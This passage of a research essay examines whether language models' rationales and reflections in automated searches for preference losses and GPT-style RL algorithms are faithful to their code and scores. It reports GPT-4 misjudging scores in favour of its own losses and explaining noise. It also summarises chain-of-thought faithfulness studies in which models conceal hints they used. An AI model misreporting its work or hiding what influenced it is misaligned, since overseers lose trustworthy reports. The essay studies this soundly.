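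Their automatic score compares the length of a description with the amount of code changed, and checks whether the description mentions the right types of files and the right kind of task. It detected only 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. It would probably not flag DBAQL either, because DBAQL's name and comments are about as long as expected and use the same words as the code.

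Similarity scores have the same weakness, because a text can be about the same subject as the code and still be wrong about what the code does. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports an average similarity between descriptions and changes of 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people, which suggests that agents describe their work at least as well as people do. However, when Gong and colleagues tried to detect mismatches with a different similarity model, it performed far worse than their simple score.

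*Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025) reports that a classifier flagged 15% of human programmers' comments as inconsistent with the code, compared with at most 4% of comments by six language models. Those models were describing existing code, which is easier than naming a loss before writing it. A reviewer could therefore give a language model the finished loss without its name, comments or rationale, and ask for a description. For DBAQL, the description would probably mention the variance but not the quantile.

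### Which mismatches a reader can catch

Losses are easier to check than most of the work in these studies because each is only about a dozen lines long, so a reader can check every line. Standard Python checkers flag unused variables, so nobody has to look for DBAQL's unused quantile by hand. A reader can find the narrow range in AQL and the halved β in temperature scaling with a line of algebra each. Lu and colleagues also found, by reading their seven losses, that five mishandle β.

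Language models can find some unfaithful claims, but how many they find seems to depend on the instructions. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether a report contained unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. Using a procedure that checked each claim against the records and a list of known error types, the same model found 87% and raised fewer false alarms. The comparison does not show which part of the procedure helped.

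To understand some losses, a reader needs the training recipe as well as the code. The decaying-weights loss is close to DPO only because each GPU handled two pairs at a time. Lu and colleagues used 128 pairs for each update, spread over eight GPUs and eight steps (own calculation). If one device had processed all 128 in a single batch with the same code, the last 22 pairs would have received 90% of the weight, and the loss would no longer have been close to DPO.

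A reader can't check claims about the data or the trained model from the code alone. They can see that PADLL halves the loss on wrongly ordered pairs, but not whether those pairs contain more labelling errors than the rest. To find out, someone would have to record which pairs have a negative ρ during training and have people judge the answers again.

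## Are the model's explanations of its scores correct?

After each score, GPT-4 usually began its next "thought" by judging the loss, and often added a cause or a lesson. These judgments are easy to check because the prompt contained every earlier score. The table shows nine judgments from the log that Lu and colleagues published, alongside the recorded scores. DPO had scored 7.888, the hinge loss 7.881, and IPO, the squared loss, 7.840.

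| Loss | Score | GPT-4's verdict | Check against the scores | Cause or lesson GPT-4 gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a fixed margin | 7.709 | Beat the hinge loss and IPO, but not DPO | Wrong about the hinge loss and IPO | None |
| DPO with an adaptive margin | 7.519 | No improvement | Right | Too much variability or penalization |
| Logistic plus hinge | 7.738 | Slightly better than DPO | Wrong: 0.150 below DPO | None |
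| Logistic plus hinge, reweighted | 7.856 | Improvement | Better than the previous mixture, 0.031 below DPO | Balancing the two parts helps |
| "Label smoothing" | 6.425 | Unsuccessful | Right | Label smoothing may not suit preference training |
| Decaying weights | 7.872 | Slight increase | 0.016 below DPO | Emphasis on recent samples can help |
| PADLL | 7.941 | Slight improvement | Right: 0.053 above DPO | Adjusting the loss for correctness is promising |
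| PADLL with a margin | 7.613 | Not effective | Right | The margin may punish correct but close decisions |
| Separate terms for the two answers, with a margin | 7.525 | No improvement | Right | A fixed margin does not help |

Both false verdicts favor the new loss, although GPT-4 only had to compare pairs of numbers. The lessons it drew also favor the new losses. After two losses scored below DPO, it credited "recent samples" in one case and a focus on "hard examples" in the other. A few lines of code could rank the losses correctly and add the ranking to the prompt, so a search need not rely on the model for this.

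The lesson about balancing conflicts with the scores as a whole. At the start of training, the logistic part supplies a third of the slope in the first mixture and two thirds in the reweighted one. The scores are 7.881 for pure hinge, 7.738 for the first mixture, 7.856 for the reweighted mixture and 7.888 for pure logistic. If these scores were reliable, they would suggest that mixing the two losses does harm.

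### Causes that the formulas make unlikely

GPT-4 attributed two of the low scores to a margin, but the margins were tiny. The fixed-margin loss subtracts 0.1 from ρ, which at β = 0.05 changes DPO's input by 0.005. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B Gemma*, which describes the public DPO model, reports an average βρ of 1.597 on its evaluation pairs. If β was also 0.05 for that model, the average ρ is about 32, over 300 times the margin.

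The PADLL variant with a margin sets it to 0.2. GPT-4's explanation was that this might hurt correct decisions close to the boundary, and the code does halve the weight of pairs with a ρ between 0 and 0.2. But few pairs fall in that range after the first updates. In the public DPO model, 72% of evaluation pairs had a positive ρ. If ρ roughly follows a bell curve, about one pair in 800 falls between 0 and 0.2 (own calculation). At the first step, every pair has a ρ of 0, so the margin halves all the weights equally, and AdamW largely cancels the effect.

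The adaptive margin made a much larger change, which GPT-4 overlooked. Let *d* be the model's log-probability for the preferred answer minus that for the rejected answer, and *d*₀ the same difference in the starting model, so that ρ = *d* − *d*₀. The code sets the margin to |*d*| − |*d*₀| and subtracts it from ρ, which gives

(*d* − |*d*|) − (*d*₀ − |*d*₀|)

If *d* is positive, the preferred answer already has the higher log-probability, the first bracket is zero, and the loss ignores the pair because small changes to the model no longer affect it. On the other pairs, the loss doubles the slope of the input. Long answers usually have lower log-probabilities than short ones, so the loss would ignore many pairs with a short preferred answer from the start of training. "Too much penalization" fits only the pairs that the loss doesn't ignore. Only further runs could show how much each effect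 contributes to the low score.

In its reflection on the last row of the table, GPT-4 again blamed a margin of 0.1. It did not mention that the same proposal had also split DPO's single term into two, one rewarding a rise in the preferred answer's log-probability and the other a fall in the rejected answer's. The split matters because DPO can lower both log-probabilities. In the public DPO model, the preferred answer's had fallen by about 67 on average and the rejected answer's by about 99, again at β = 0.05. At those averages, DPO pushes the preferred answer up with 17% of its maximum force, and the split loss does so with 97% (own calculation).

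GPT-4 did better when the error message showed the cause. Two of its proposals returned one average loss for the whole batch, but the unit test required one value per pair. After the first one failed, GPT-4 correctly wrote that the loss should be calculated per example, but its next proposal averaged again. It fixed the code on the following attempt.

### The label-smoothing case

Label smoothing is an old technique for keeping a classifier from becoming too certain. Instead of training the classifier to give the correct label a probability of 1, developers use a target such as 0.9. For a predicted probability *p* and a target *t*, the usual cross-entropy loss is

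−*t* log *p* − (1 − *t*) log(1 − *p*)

The loss is lowest when *p* = *t*. In a preference loss, *p* is the implied probability that a rater prefers the preferred answer. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the matching result for DPO, where the loss is lowest at βρ = log(η/(1 − η)) if a label is right with probability η. For η = 0.9, βρ is 2.20, so ρ is 44 when β = 0.05.

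GPT-4's first version had its minimum at a probability of 0.905, as label smoothing should. It failed the unit test only because its output had the wrong shape. While repairing this, GPT-4 changed the loss itself. The new code added two cross-entropies for the same *p*, one with a target of 0.9 and one with a target that was apparently meant to be 0.05. But the code multiplies zeros by 0.05, so the second target is 0. The sum is

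−0.9 log *p* − 1.1 log(1 − *p*)

which is lowest at *p* = 0.45, where ρ is about −4. A second target of 0.05 would have moved the minimum only to 0.475, still below one half. The repaired loss is exactly twice the cross-entropy with a target of 0.45. It trains the model as though 55% of the labels were wrong.

| βρ | DPO | Label smoothing with target 0.9 | GPT-4's repaired loss |
|---|---|---|---|
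| −1 | 1.313 | 1.213 | 1.527 |
| −0.2 | 0.798 | 0.778 | 1.376 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.413 | 1.727 |
| 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 2.630 |

DPO's loss decreases steadily down its column. The repaired loss is lowest just below zero and then rises steeply, so training moves the model slightly towards the rejected answers and penalizes it for learning the preferences.

The model trained with this loss scored 6.425, 1.463 below DPO. GPT-4 concluded that label smoothing may not suit preference training. The run could not support that conclusion, because the loss was no longer label smoothing.

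Some of the drop comes from losing the benefit of preference training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge model compares single answers, the researchers' DPO model beat the starting model in 79% of comparisons. The last proposal in the log suggests how the starting model might score on MT-Bench. Its loss multiplies a logistic term by the average distance between the new log-probabilities and the starting ones, so the loss is already at its minimum of zero when training begins. A model trained with this loss should hardly change, and it scored 7.331. If this is close to the starting model's score, the repaired label-smoothing loss made the model considerably worse than no preference training.

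Researchers had already used label smoothing in preference losses. If the assumed error rate is 10%, conservative DPO, which *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) credits to Mitchell (2023), adds 90% of the DPO loss to 10% of the same loss with the two answers swapped. This sum is the middle loss in the table. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes conservative DPO as a linear interpolation between the two losses.

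*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) compares conservative DPO with DPO on MT-Bench, using two versions of Llama 3 8B and two training setups.

| Setup | Model | DPO | Conservative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpsteer2 | Base | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Helpsteer2 | Instruct | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Zephyr | Base | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Zephyr | Instruct | 8.3 | 8.2 |

The largest difference is 0.2, and it favours label smoothing. These models differ from the Gemma model used in the search, but none of them shows a drop close to 1.5 points.

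*Provably Robust DPO* proposes a different correction, which subtracts the swapped loss instead of adding it. For an error rate ε, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

((1 − ε) × DPO loss − ε × swapped DPO loss) / (1 − 2ε)

and suggests that an ε between 0.05 and 0.2 covers most real labelling noise. With ε = 0.1, this loss keeps falling as ρ rises, so unlike conservative DPO it sets no target for the model to stop at. Both methods are meant for noisy labels, yet they treat a confident model in opposite ways. Mintlify's *dpo trainer*, a copy of the documentation for the training library TRL, lists robust DPO among its options, with a label-smoothing setting for the share of flipped labels.

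### Is there a difference to explain?

GPT-4's explanations assume that two scores differ because the losses differ. For most of the losses in the log, that is doubtful. Four of the models learned from practically the same loss:

| Model | Difference from DPO | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' DPO model | None | 7.888 |
| Decaying weights | Weights of 0.474 and 0.526 within each pair of examples | 7.872 |
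| Public DPO model | None | 7.810 |
| DPO with a fixed margin | Input shifted by 0.005 | 7.709 |

The public model's score matches the 7.81 that Hugging Face reports. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.08 (own calculation). This is a rough estimate, since there are only four scores and other people trained the public model, perhaps with small differences in setup. But the best discovered loss scored only 0.090 higher than DPO, and LRML only 0.028 higher. PADLL and its version with a margin are nearly the same loss, yet their scores differ by 0.328. That gap probably overstates the usual noise, because PADLL stands out in the log for its high score.

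Part of the noise comes from the test. An MT-Bench score averages about 160 grades, two for each of 80 questions, so LRML's lead over DPO is 4.5 grade points in total. Five answers graded one point higher would account for it. *SimPO* (2024), which introduces another preference loss, reports that MT-Bench separates methods poorly and that small differences may be random, because the test has few questions and the judge grades each answer on its own. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) reports that the same model often gets different scores on the same MT-Bench question.

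Training also adds noise, and the amount varies by method. *CaveBench* (2026), which tests physical reasoning, repeated preference training with a new random seed for two human-designed losses, SimPO and KTO. With SimPO, the overall score was 57.2% both times, but the score on questions with four events differed by two points. With KTO, the overall score went from 47.8% to 50.3%, and the four-event score from 35.0% to 41.5%.

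The results on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, are inconclusive for PADLL. With a correction for answer length, its model won 14.9% of comparisons with GPT-4, the researchers' DPO model won 12.8%, and the public DPO model won 14.7%. Lu and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.7 points for each, which reflect the uncertainty of the evaluation but not the effect of training a model again.

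If the standard deviation between runs is 0.08, a gain of 0.090 would be twice its standard error after seven runs with each loss. A gain of 0.028 would require 67 runs with each loss (own calculation). On the researchers' eight GPUs, the first comparison would take seven hours and the second 67 hours, which is longer than the whole search took.

Choosing the best of many losses makes luck more important. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. So 100 losses as good as DPO would on average produce a top score about 0.20 above DPO's true average, more than twice the gain in the search. Many of the proposed losses were probably worse than DPO, and some may really have been better. But each loss was run only once, so when the model's reflection gives a cause for a difference of a few hundredths, the model is probably explaining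 noise. The label-smoothing score is too low for noise to be a likely explanation.

### Reflections in an archive

For each new algorithm, Xia and colleagues' system, POISE, shows the model the learning curves, the gradient sizes, the results on six mathematics tests and the results of the parent algorithm. The model uses these to write a diagnosis, which is stored in an archive for use in later proposals. The search tested 64 algorithms, including GRPO itself, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GRPO had an overall score of 47.8 and the best variant, VM-AV-GRPO, reached 52.5. Xia and colleagues report the gain as 4.6 points (the 0.1-point discrepancy is due to rounding).

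Most of the gain comes from six AIME problems. The overall score gives the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions a weight of 0.2 each and the other four tests 0.15 each. On AIME25, the best variant solved 13 of 30 problems, compared with GRPO's 8. This difference of five problems accounts for 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained, and one more problem on AIME24 accounts for another 0.7 (own calculation).

On both AIME tests and a third competition, AMC, a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is correct. A model that gets a problem right in 2% of attempts still has a 48% chance of solving it under this rule, so repeating the test could change the result. On the three tests with only one attempt, the best variant, VM-AV-GRPO, gained 1.2 points on one and lost 0.4 and 0.1 on the others, which together add about 0.1 points to the overall score. The new algorithm may have made the model's attempts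 more varied without making the model more reliable. Xia and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and they selected VM-AV-GRPO as the best of 64 variants.

### What analytic-variance scaling changes

Xia and colleagues link much of the improvement to "analytic-variance scaling". AV-GRPO, which introduced it, scored 50.9. Its parent, BN-GRPO, had scored 44.2. According to the diagnosis, BN-GRPO weakened the learning signal from rare successes, and AV-GRPO restored it by dividing by a theoretical standard deviation:

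σ = √(mean of squared rewards − square of the mean reward)

But this is another way of writing the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which GRPO already uses. With one correct answer in eight, σ is 0.331 and the correct answer's advantage is 2.65, just as under GRPO.

The printed formulas differ only in that GRPO adds a tiny constant under the square root, while AV-GRPO sets a floor on σ. With rewards of only 0 and 1 and groups of eight, the smallest σ above zero is 0.331, so a floor below that has no effect. The floor could matter when all the answers are wrong and their rewards differ slightly because of formatting. GRPO would then magnify these small differences, and the floor would limit how much.

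The diagnosis makes more sense as a comparison with BN-GRPO, which divides the advantages in every group by one number for the whole batch. A lone success in a group of eight then counts 1.75 times as much as a success in a group with four. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation raises this to 2.65 times. AV-GRPO therefore undid a change that BN-GRPO had made. That may explain why it scored higher than its parent, but it cannot explain why it scored 3.1 points higher than GRPO, which had the same scaling from the start. (What dividing by the standard deviation optimizes is a separate question.)

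AV-GRPO also had a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a lower entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly training rewards varied output. Either change, the floor, or chance could have produced the gain over GRPO. In their appendix, Xia and colleagues attribute the result to a small set of coordinated changes, but the name and the main text attribute it mostly to the scaling.

The diagnoses also count the same effect as a defect in GRPO, the weaker algorithm, and a strength in AV-GRPO, the better one. The appendix describes a small standard deviation as a problem for GRPO because it inflates the advantages of rare successes and causes sudden large updates. It then describes it as a benefit of AV-GRPO that rarer successes "naturally produce stronger positive updates". An explanation that can treat the same effect either way could fit almost any result.

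VM-AV-GRPO changes the calculation more. It leaves badly formatted answers out of the statistics and smooths the mean reward with two constants, α and β (unrelated to DPO's β). If both are set to 1 for illustration, one correct answer among eight well-formatted ones gives a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The correct answer's advantage is then 2.0, less than GRPO's 2.65. With these constants, the best algorithm in the search amplifies rare successes less than the baseline does. This does not fit the explanation that the signal from such successes became ever stronger.

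### What speaks for keeping reflections

Some of the diagnoses are right about the formula. According to the one that led to VM-AV-GRPO, a well-formatted wrong answer could get a positive advantage when badly formatted answers pull down the group's mean. Suppose a group has one correct answer that scores 1, three wrong answers that score 0 and four badly formatted answers that score −1. The mean is −0.375, so the three wrong answers are above average and get an advantage of about +0.54. Training would make them more likely. Leaving out the badly formatted answers removes this flaw. But VM-AV-GRPO also added the smoothing, a length adjustment and new entropy control, so its gain of 1.6 points over AV-GRPO has several possible causes.

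In the three lines of descent that the appendix follows in detail, five of nine diagnosed changes raised the overall score and four lowered it (own count). For example, one diagnosis was that FA-GRPO caused the model to drift by giving every wrong answer in an all-wrong group the same penalty. DFR-GRPO, which corrected this, scored 49.0, compared with 49.9 for FA-GRPO. Xia and colleagues chose these lines as illustrations, so the count is weak evidence about the other diagnoses. It also doesn't measure how the search would have done without the diagnoses.

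The archive preserved some weak algorithms that had strong descendants. BN-GRPO scored 3.6 points below GRPO, yet the best variant descends from it. In 11 of 21 rounds, the parent with the strongest later descendant was not the highest scorer among those selected. This supports keeping more algorithms than just the current leaders, but it is weaker evidence for the written diagnoses, because the rule for choosing parents also used scores, diversity and a statistical estimate of future gains. A parent whose score was low by chance will also tend to have better-scoring descendants, regardless of its written diagnosis.

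In their limitations section, Xia and colleagues say that readers should treat their interpretations as "evidence-grounded hypotheses", since no controlled experiment identified which component produced each gain. It seems right to treat a model's stored reflections the same way. Writing one takes little compute compared with a training run, and it can help researchers find a flaw that they would not have found from the score. But a model that uses these reflections to write later proposals should be able to tell tested causes from guesses. In Lu and colleagues' search, a note that label smoothing had failed would have steered GPT-4 away from a method that it had never actually tried.

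Language models may also need help with the tests. In *AbGen* (2025), human evaluators rated plans for ablation studies, and the best model at the time, DeepSeek-R1-0528, did much worse than human experts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examines agents that explain how small parts of a neural network work. The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses grounded in the evidence, but their test plans were often incomplete or their code failed. The paper recommends leaving failed experiments visible to human reviewers. For AV-GRPO, a short, useful plan would be to train GRPO with only the floor, only the format penalty and only the lower entropy coefficient, several times each, and compare the results with repeated runs of unmodified GRPO and the full algorithm.

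## Does the rationale influence the search or predict the score?

GPT-4's explanations of its results were often wrong, but even a wrong explanation can help a search if writing it leads the model to better code. Researchers can test this by running the search again without the explanations. To test separately whether convincing rationales predict good scores, they have to judge the rationales before training and compare those judgments with the scores.

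### Searches with and without written thoughts

For training objectives, the most direct evidence comes from the CIFAR-10 pilot by Lu and colleagues. They used each loss that GPT-4 proposed to train a small image classifier for five epochs and returned the accuracy on held-out images. The search did about equally well with and without the "thought" in the context, averaged over three runs, but removing the scores made it worse.

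This ablation is weak evidence that thoughts don't matter. Lu and colleagues published the comparison only as curves, without the numbers, and only a large effect can be detected with three runs. Changing the sampling temperature or showing GPT-4 only the best earlier losses also made little difference to the search, so it may have been too easy for any of these choices to matter. They did not repeat the ablation on preference losses.

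More evidence comes from searches for heuristics, short rules that make the decisions inside a larger algorithm. Testing a heuristic usually takes far less compute than training a language model, so researchers can run many more trials. FunSearch works without rationales. It shows a model some high-scoring programs and prompts it to write another, and *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (2024) notes that even a model that only completes code can do this.

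*Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong et al., 2024) paired each heuristic with a "thought", a few sentences describing the idea behind it. One task was online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and a heuristic chooses a bin for each. The table shows the percentage of extra bins, relative to a theoretical minimum, used by the best heuristics from four versions of the search with GPT-3.5.

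| Earlier heuristics shown as | GPT-3.5 wrote | Three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 2.92, 1.25, 3.53 | 2.57 |
| Thoughts | Thought, then code in a separate request | 3.72, 1.66, 1.00 | 2.13 |
| Thoughts and code | Thought, then code in a separate request | 0.79, 0.76, 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Thoughts and code | Thought and code together | 0.68, 0.67, 0.62 | 0.66 |

Every run of the full method beat every run of the other three versions. Thoughts alone did about as poorly as code alone, so the benefit came from having both. Code-only search did no better than the best answer from 10,000 independent requests to GPT-3.5, which scored 2.44. FunSearch had already found a better heuristic without thoughts, scoring 0.97 on the same test, but it used around a million requests compared with 2,000 for the full method. Thoughts seem to have made the search much more efficient, but a search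 can find good heuristics without them.

Another ablation in the same paper is less clear. It compares code alone with thoughts plus code, and in both cases the model's only instruction was to write a heuristic different from the earlier ones. On the kind of problem used in the search, adding thoughts cut the excess bins from 3.2% to 1.0%. With larger bins and 5,000 items, however, the heuristic from the code-only search used 12.5% too many bins, and the one from the search with thoughts used 55.5% too many. That excess fell to 1.4% when Liu and colleagues added an instruction to look for the common idea behind several heuristics, so the effect of the thoughts depended heavily on how the model was told to use them.

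*ReEvo* (2024) tests how reflections affect a search for heuristics. A language model compares heuristics that have already run and writes down what seems to make one better, and later prompts include this advice. The heuristics were meant to help an algorithm find short routes through 100 cities. Routes averaged 8.40 in length with all reflections, 8.46 without the short-term ones, which compare individual heuristics, and 8.61 without the long-term ones. Sampling the model without any evolution gave 8.64. When the prompts hid what the problem was, the average was 8.96 with all reflections, and 9.05 and 9.32 for the two versions with some removed. The spread was 0.7 to 0.8 for each, so those differences could easily be chance.

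*ReEvo* also measured whether reflections make a search less erratic. The model changed one heuristic 40 times in a row, and the researchers calculated how closely each score resembled the next. Their results imply a correlation between consecutive scores of about 0.03 without reflections and 0.46 with them (own calculation). With reflections, a good heuristic was more likely to lead to another good one. The paper limits its claims to searches with about 100 evaluations. The differences between methods nearly vanish with a large number of evaluations, according to the paper.

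Ablations from 2025 and 2026 mostly favour written text as well:

- In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025), removing the thought lowered performance by 4.75% on a simulated lunar lander and by 10.04% on a racing game. Removing the operators that use images cost 42% and 16%.
- *Generalizable Heuristic Generation Through LLMs with Meta-Optimization* (2025) reports that routes through 200 cities were 0.332% longer than optimal when the model wrote ideas before code, and 0.390% longer when it did not (averages of three runs).
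- In *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025), a second model judges each candidate. On a plotting benchmark, the result fell from 59.85 to 54.30 when the researchers passed on only the judge's score and withheld its suggestions.
- *OPINE-World* (2026) describes agents that write a program to model an unfamiliar game. When the researchers deleted comments and explanations from the saved program, the agents needed 438 actions on average to clear the third level, compared with 217. The medians were closer, at 289 and 227 (own calculation), because two of the five runs without comments went very badly.

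These experiments remove different things, though. A judge's suggestions contain information about the candidate that a score lacks, and a comment can record what the agent has already observed. A rationale written before the test contains no new evidence about the loss.

### A preregistered test with a different result

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built a system whose agent had to write a hypothesis and a numerical prediction, code and test an algorithm, and then compare the result with the prediction. A second agent proposed a new way of looking at the problem whenever progress stalled. The algorithm the system found for detecting recurring patterns in DNA outperformed a standard tool, averaging 0.842 against 0.803.

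Smith then asked whether the hypotheses and predictions had contributed to this success. He preregistered the ablation and compared ten versions of the loop with repeated independent samples from the same model and prompt. Seven versions failed to beat the samples. The full system scored below them and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version had no hypotheses or predictions, and its agent saw only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt.

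Smith also found that a worksheet for reconciling predictions with results made the agent's work look more coherent, but the stripped-down loop scored higher. A reviewer judging the search by its written record would have preferred the worse version. The text influenced the search by changing which algorithms the agent proposed, but this did not raise the score. Smith is the only author, and his ablation covers a single type of problem, so other groups should repeat it.

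Researchers also disagree about how much elaborate search contributes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares elaborate search systems with two simple methods, which are to take independent samples and to show the model some earlier programs that ran successfully. At equal budgets, at least one simple method matched or beat the elaborate system in every setting. This comparison somewhat favours the simple methods, because only one of them had to succeed. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that the two simple methods did worse on the three domains it tested, though it also proposes a simple method of its own.

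The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. The bin-packing experiment used GPT-3.5, which wrote its answer directly, so removing the thought also removed the only place it could plan in words. Many newer models reason at length before answering, so deleting a "thought" field from their output would remove much less of their planning. Nobody seems to have tested this by running the same search with both kinds of model.

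### How an incorrect rationale can help

Asking for a rationale may make the search more varied. A model that sees only code may make small edits to it, whereas a model that first has to state a new idea is more likely to write a different kind of program. The model can be wrong about why the program will work and still add variety, as long as its idea differs from the earlier ones.

Writing a rationale can also lead a model to known methods. In the CIFAR-10 pilot, GPT-4 proposed a loss with label smoothing, adjusted the amount of smoothing, tried a squared error, and then combined the two ideas, which improved the accuracy again. Naming a technique can be enough for the model to reproduce a useful formula, even if it gives the wrong reason for using it.

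Extra text alone does not seem to be enough. *SRPO* (2026) tests this in a different setting, where a model learns to solve mathematics problems using written reflections. The model solved 65.8% of the problems in a 2024 competition without reflections and 66.5% with reflections that did not match the problem. Matching reflections added 7.5 points. Shuffling the sentences in correct reflections removed most of the benefit. The content therefore mattered, but a specific, coherent reflection can still name the wrong cause.

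Sometimes the benefit of reflection comes from just trying again. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models reflected on a failed answer and then made another attempt. All of them improved, but they repeated the same type of mistake more often than chance would predict. A plain instruction to retry worked about as well as two of the reflection prompts.

Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, offer a theory of when stated ideas should help. In their method, the search keeps and combines ideas, and the model writes code only to test them. Suppose the search picks whichever candidate does best on *n* test problems. Its expected shortfall on new problems, compared with the best possible heuristic, is then at most

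searching over code: √(*I*(code)/2*n*)

searching over ideas: δ + √(*I*(idea)/2*n*)

Here *I* measures how much the winner depends on the particular test problems, and performance on each problem is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. There are usually fewer ideas than programs, so *I* can be smaller for a search over ideas, which makes that search less likely to overfit. But it can lose up to δ by using one standard program for each idea instead of the best program. Searching over ideas has the better guarantee if programs with the same idea perform about equally well.

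That condition may not hold for preference losses. The annealed loss and the "adaptive quantile" loss share one idea and differ mainly in how gradually they apply it, yet their scores are 0.284 apart. If most of that gap is real, the steepness of the transition affects the score more than the idea does, and a rationale that gives only the idea leaves it out. The mistaken quantile idea may still have led GPT-4 to try the gentler transition, or it may have had no effect on the formula.

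### Whether the stated reason influenced the code

Removing all thoughts shows whether they help on average, but not whether a particular rationale is faithful. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) comes closer to answering that question by estimating how much each part of a prompt contributed to the code that a model wrote. For six language models, the largest contributions came from the example code and a short instruction to either refine it or create something new.

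GPT-4's rationales for the losses in the 2024 search may overstate the role of an idea and understate the role of the examples in its prompt. All seven published losses contain DPO's logistic loss, which was in GPT-4's first prompt, and three also contain the hinge loss from the same prompt (own count). However, GPT-4 might have used these familiar losses even if the prompt had not included them.

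Experiments on reasoning models suggest that such omissions are common. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time. DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained a model in six environments where choosing a hinted wrong answer earned the reward. The model learned to choose that answer on over 99% of prompts, but in five of the environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

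In an earlier experiment, described in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. The answer changed often on some tasks and hardly at all on others, so a single rate for a model across all tasks would be misleading.

These rates do not apply directly to losses. A multiple-choice answer either follows the hint or does not, but a model can write the same loss in many ways and borrow only part of an example, so researchers would need to sample many proposals and compare their formulas. A rationale for a loss also predicts how training will go, while the hint experiments test only whether the model reports what influenced it.

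GPT-4 wrote its "thought" before the code, but a newer model may work out the whole loss in its private reasoning before filling in the "thought" field. The rationale would then summarize a decision the model had already made.

Researchers could adapt the hint experiment by adding a loss with a falsely high score to the prompt. They would count how often new proposals borrow from that loss, compared with when the prompt gives its true score, and how often the rationales mention it. No published search for losses appears to include this test, or one in which researchers edit the rationale before the model writes the code.

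### Promising ideas and their results

Even an unfaithful rationale could predict a good score, and the nearest evidence on this comes from research ideas. Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some by human experts and others by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after the work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the changes in the average scores:

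| Quality | Language model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the ideas were tested, reviewers expected the model's ideas to be more effective than the experts', with average scores of 6.00 and 4.83. After the experiments, the averages were 4.13 for the model's ideas and 4.78 for the experts', a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewers had often speculated about effectiveness at first, and they applied a stricter standard once they had experimental results.

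How the ideas were selected may explain part of the drop. The language model system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament without testing any, which favours ideas that sound persuasive. Lu and colleagues' search selected losses by their scores instead, so its winning rationales did not have to be persuasive. A system that screens rationales before training could also favour persuasive ideas, as the tournament did.

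Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested prediction more directly. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked language models which method had won on more benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9% of 1,585 pairs, and other leading models of the time did about as well. When trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given access to older papers, GPT-4.1 was right on 77%.

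Each model compared every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the correct method both times. Random guessing on each order would score 25%, so 51.9% shows some consistency but doesn't show that the model could tell good methods from bad ones.

Experts did no better. On 45 pairs about language models, the majority vote of five researchers was right on 22 (48.9%) and the trained model was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the size of the model's lead is uncertain. Wen and colleagues also found that mathematical complexity often misled the experts when the more complex method was worse. A loss with "dynamic", "adaptive" and "quantile" in its name could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

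Wen and colleagues found that written reasoning did not help GPT-4.1 predict. They had it write explanations and trained it on those that ended in the correct prediction. Its accuracy was 48%, compared with 77% when it was trained on the outcomes alone. They suspect that many of the explanations were unsound even though the predictions were right. A model can therefore learn to recognise methods that work without being able to give a good reason why they do.

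The trained model was right on 63.6% of comparisons between unpublished ideas, including some written by an AI system. This figure is probably a better guide to its accuracy on new losses than the 77% for published methods. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models for the same task, using results from public leaderboards.

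The log published by Lu and colleagues allows only a rough check of whether rationales predict the scores of losses. GPT-4 gave a hopeful rationale for every loss. If those rationales are treated as forecasts of an improvement over DPO, they were wrong for 13 of the 14 losses that went on to training, though noise may account for the results closest to DPO's.

A proper test would include both successful and failed losses. Some raters, human or model, would see only the rationale, others only the code, and others both. They would predict which of two losses gives the higher average score over several training runs. If raters with both predict better than raters with the code alone, the rationale contains useful information. Another group could see the code with a rationale from a different loss, to measure how much a well-written but irrelevant rationale sways them.

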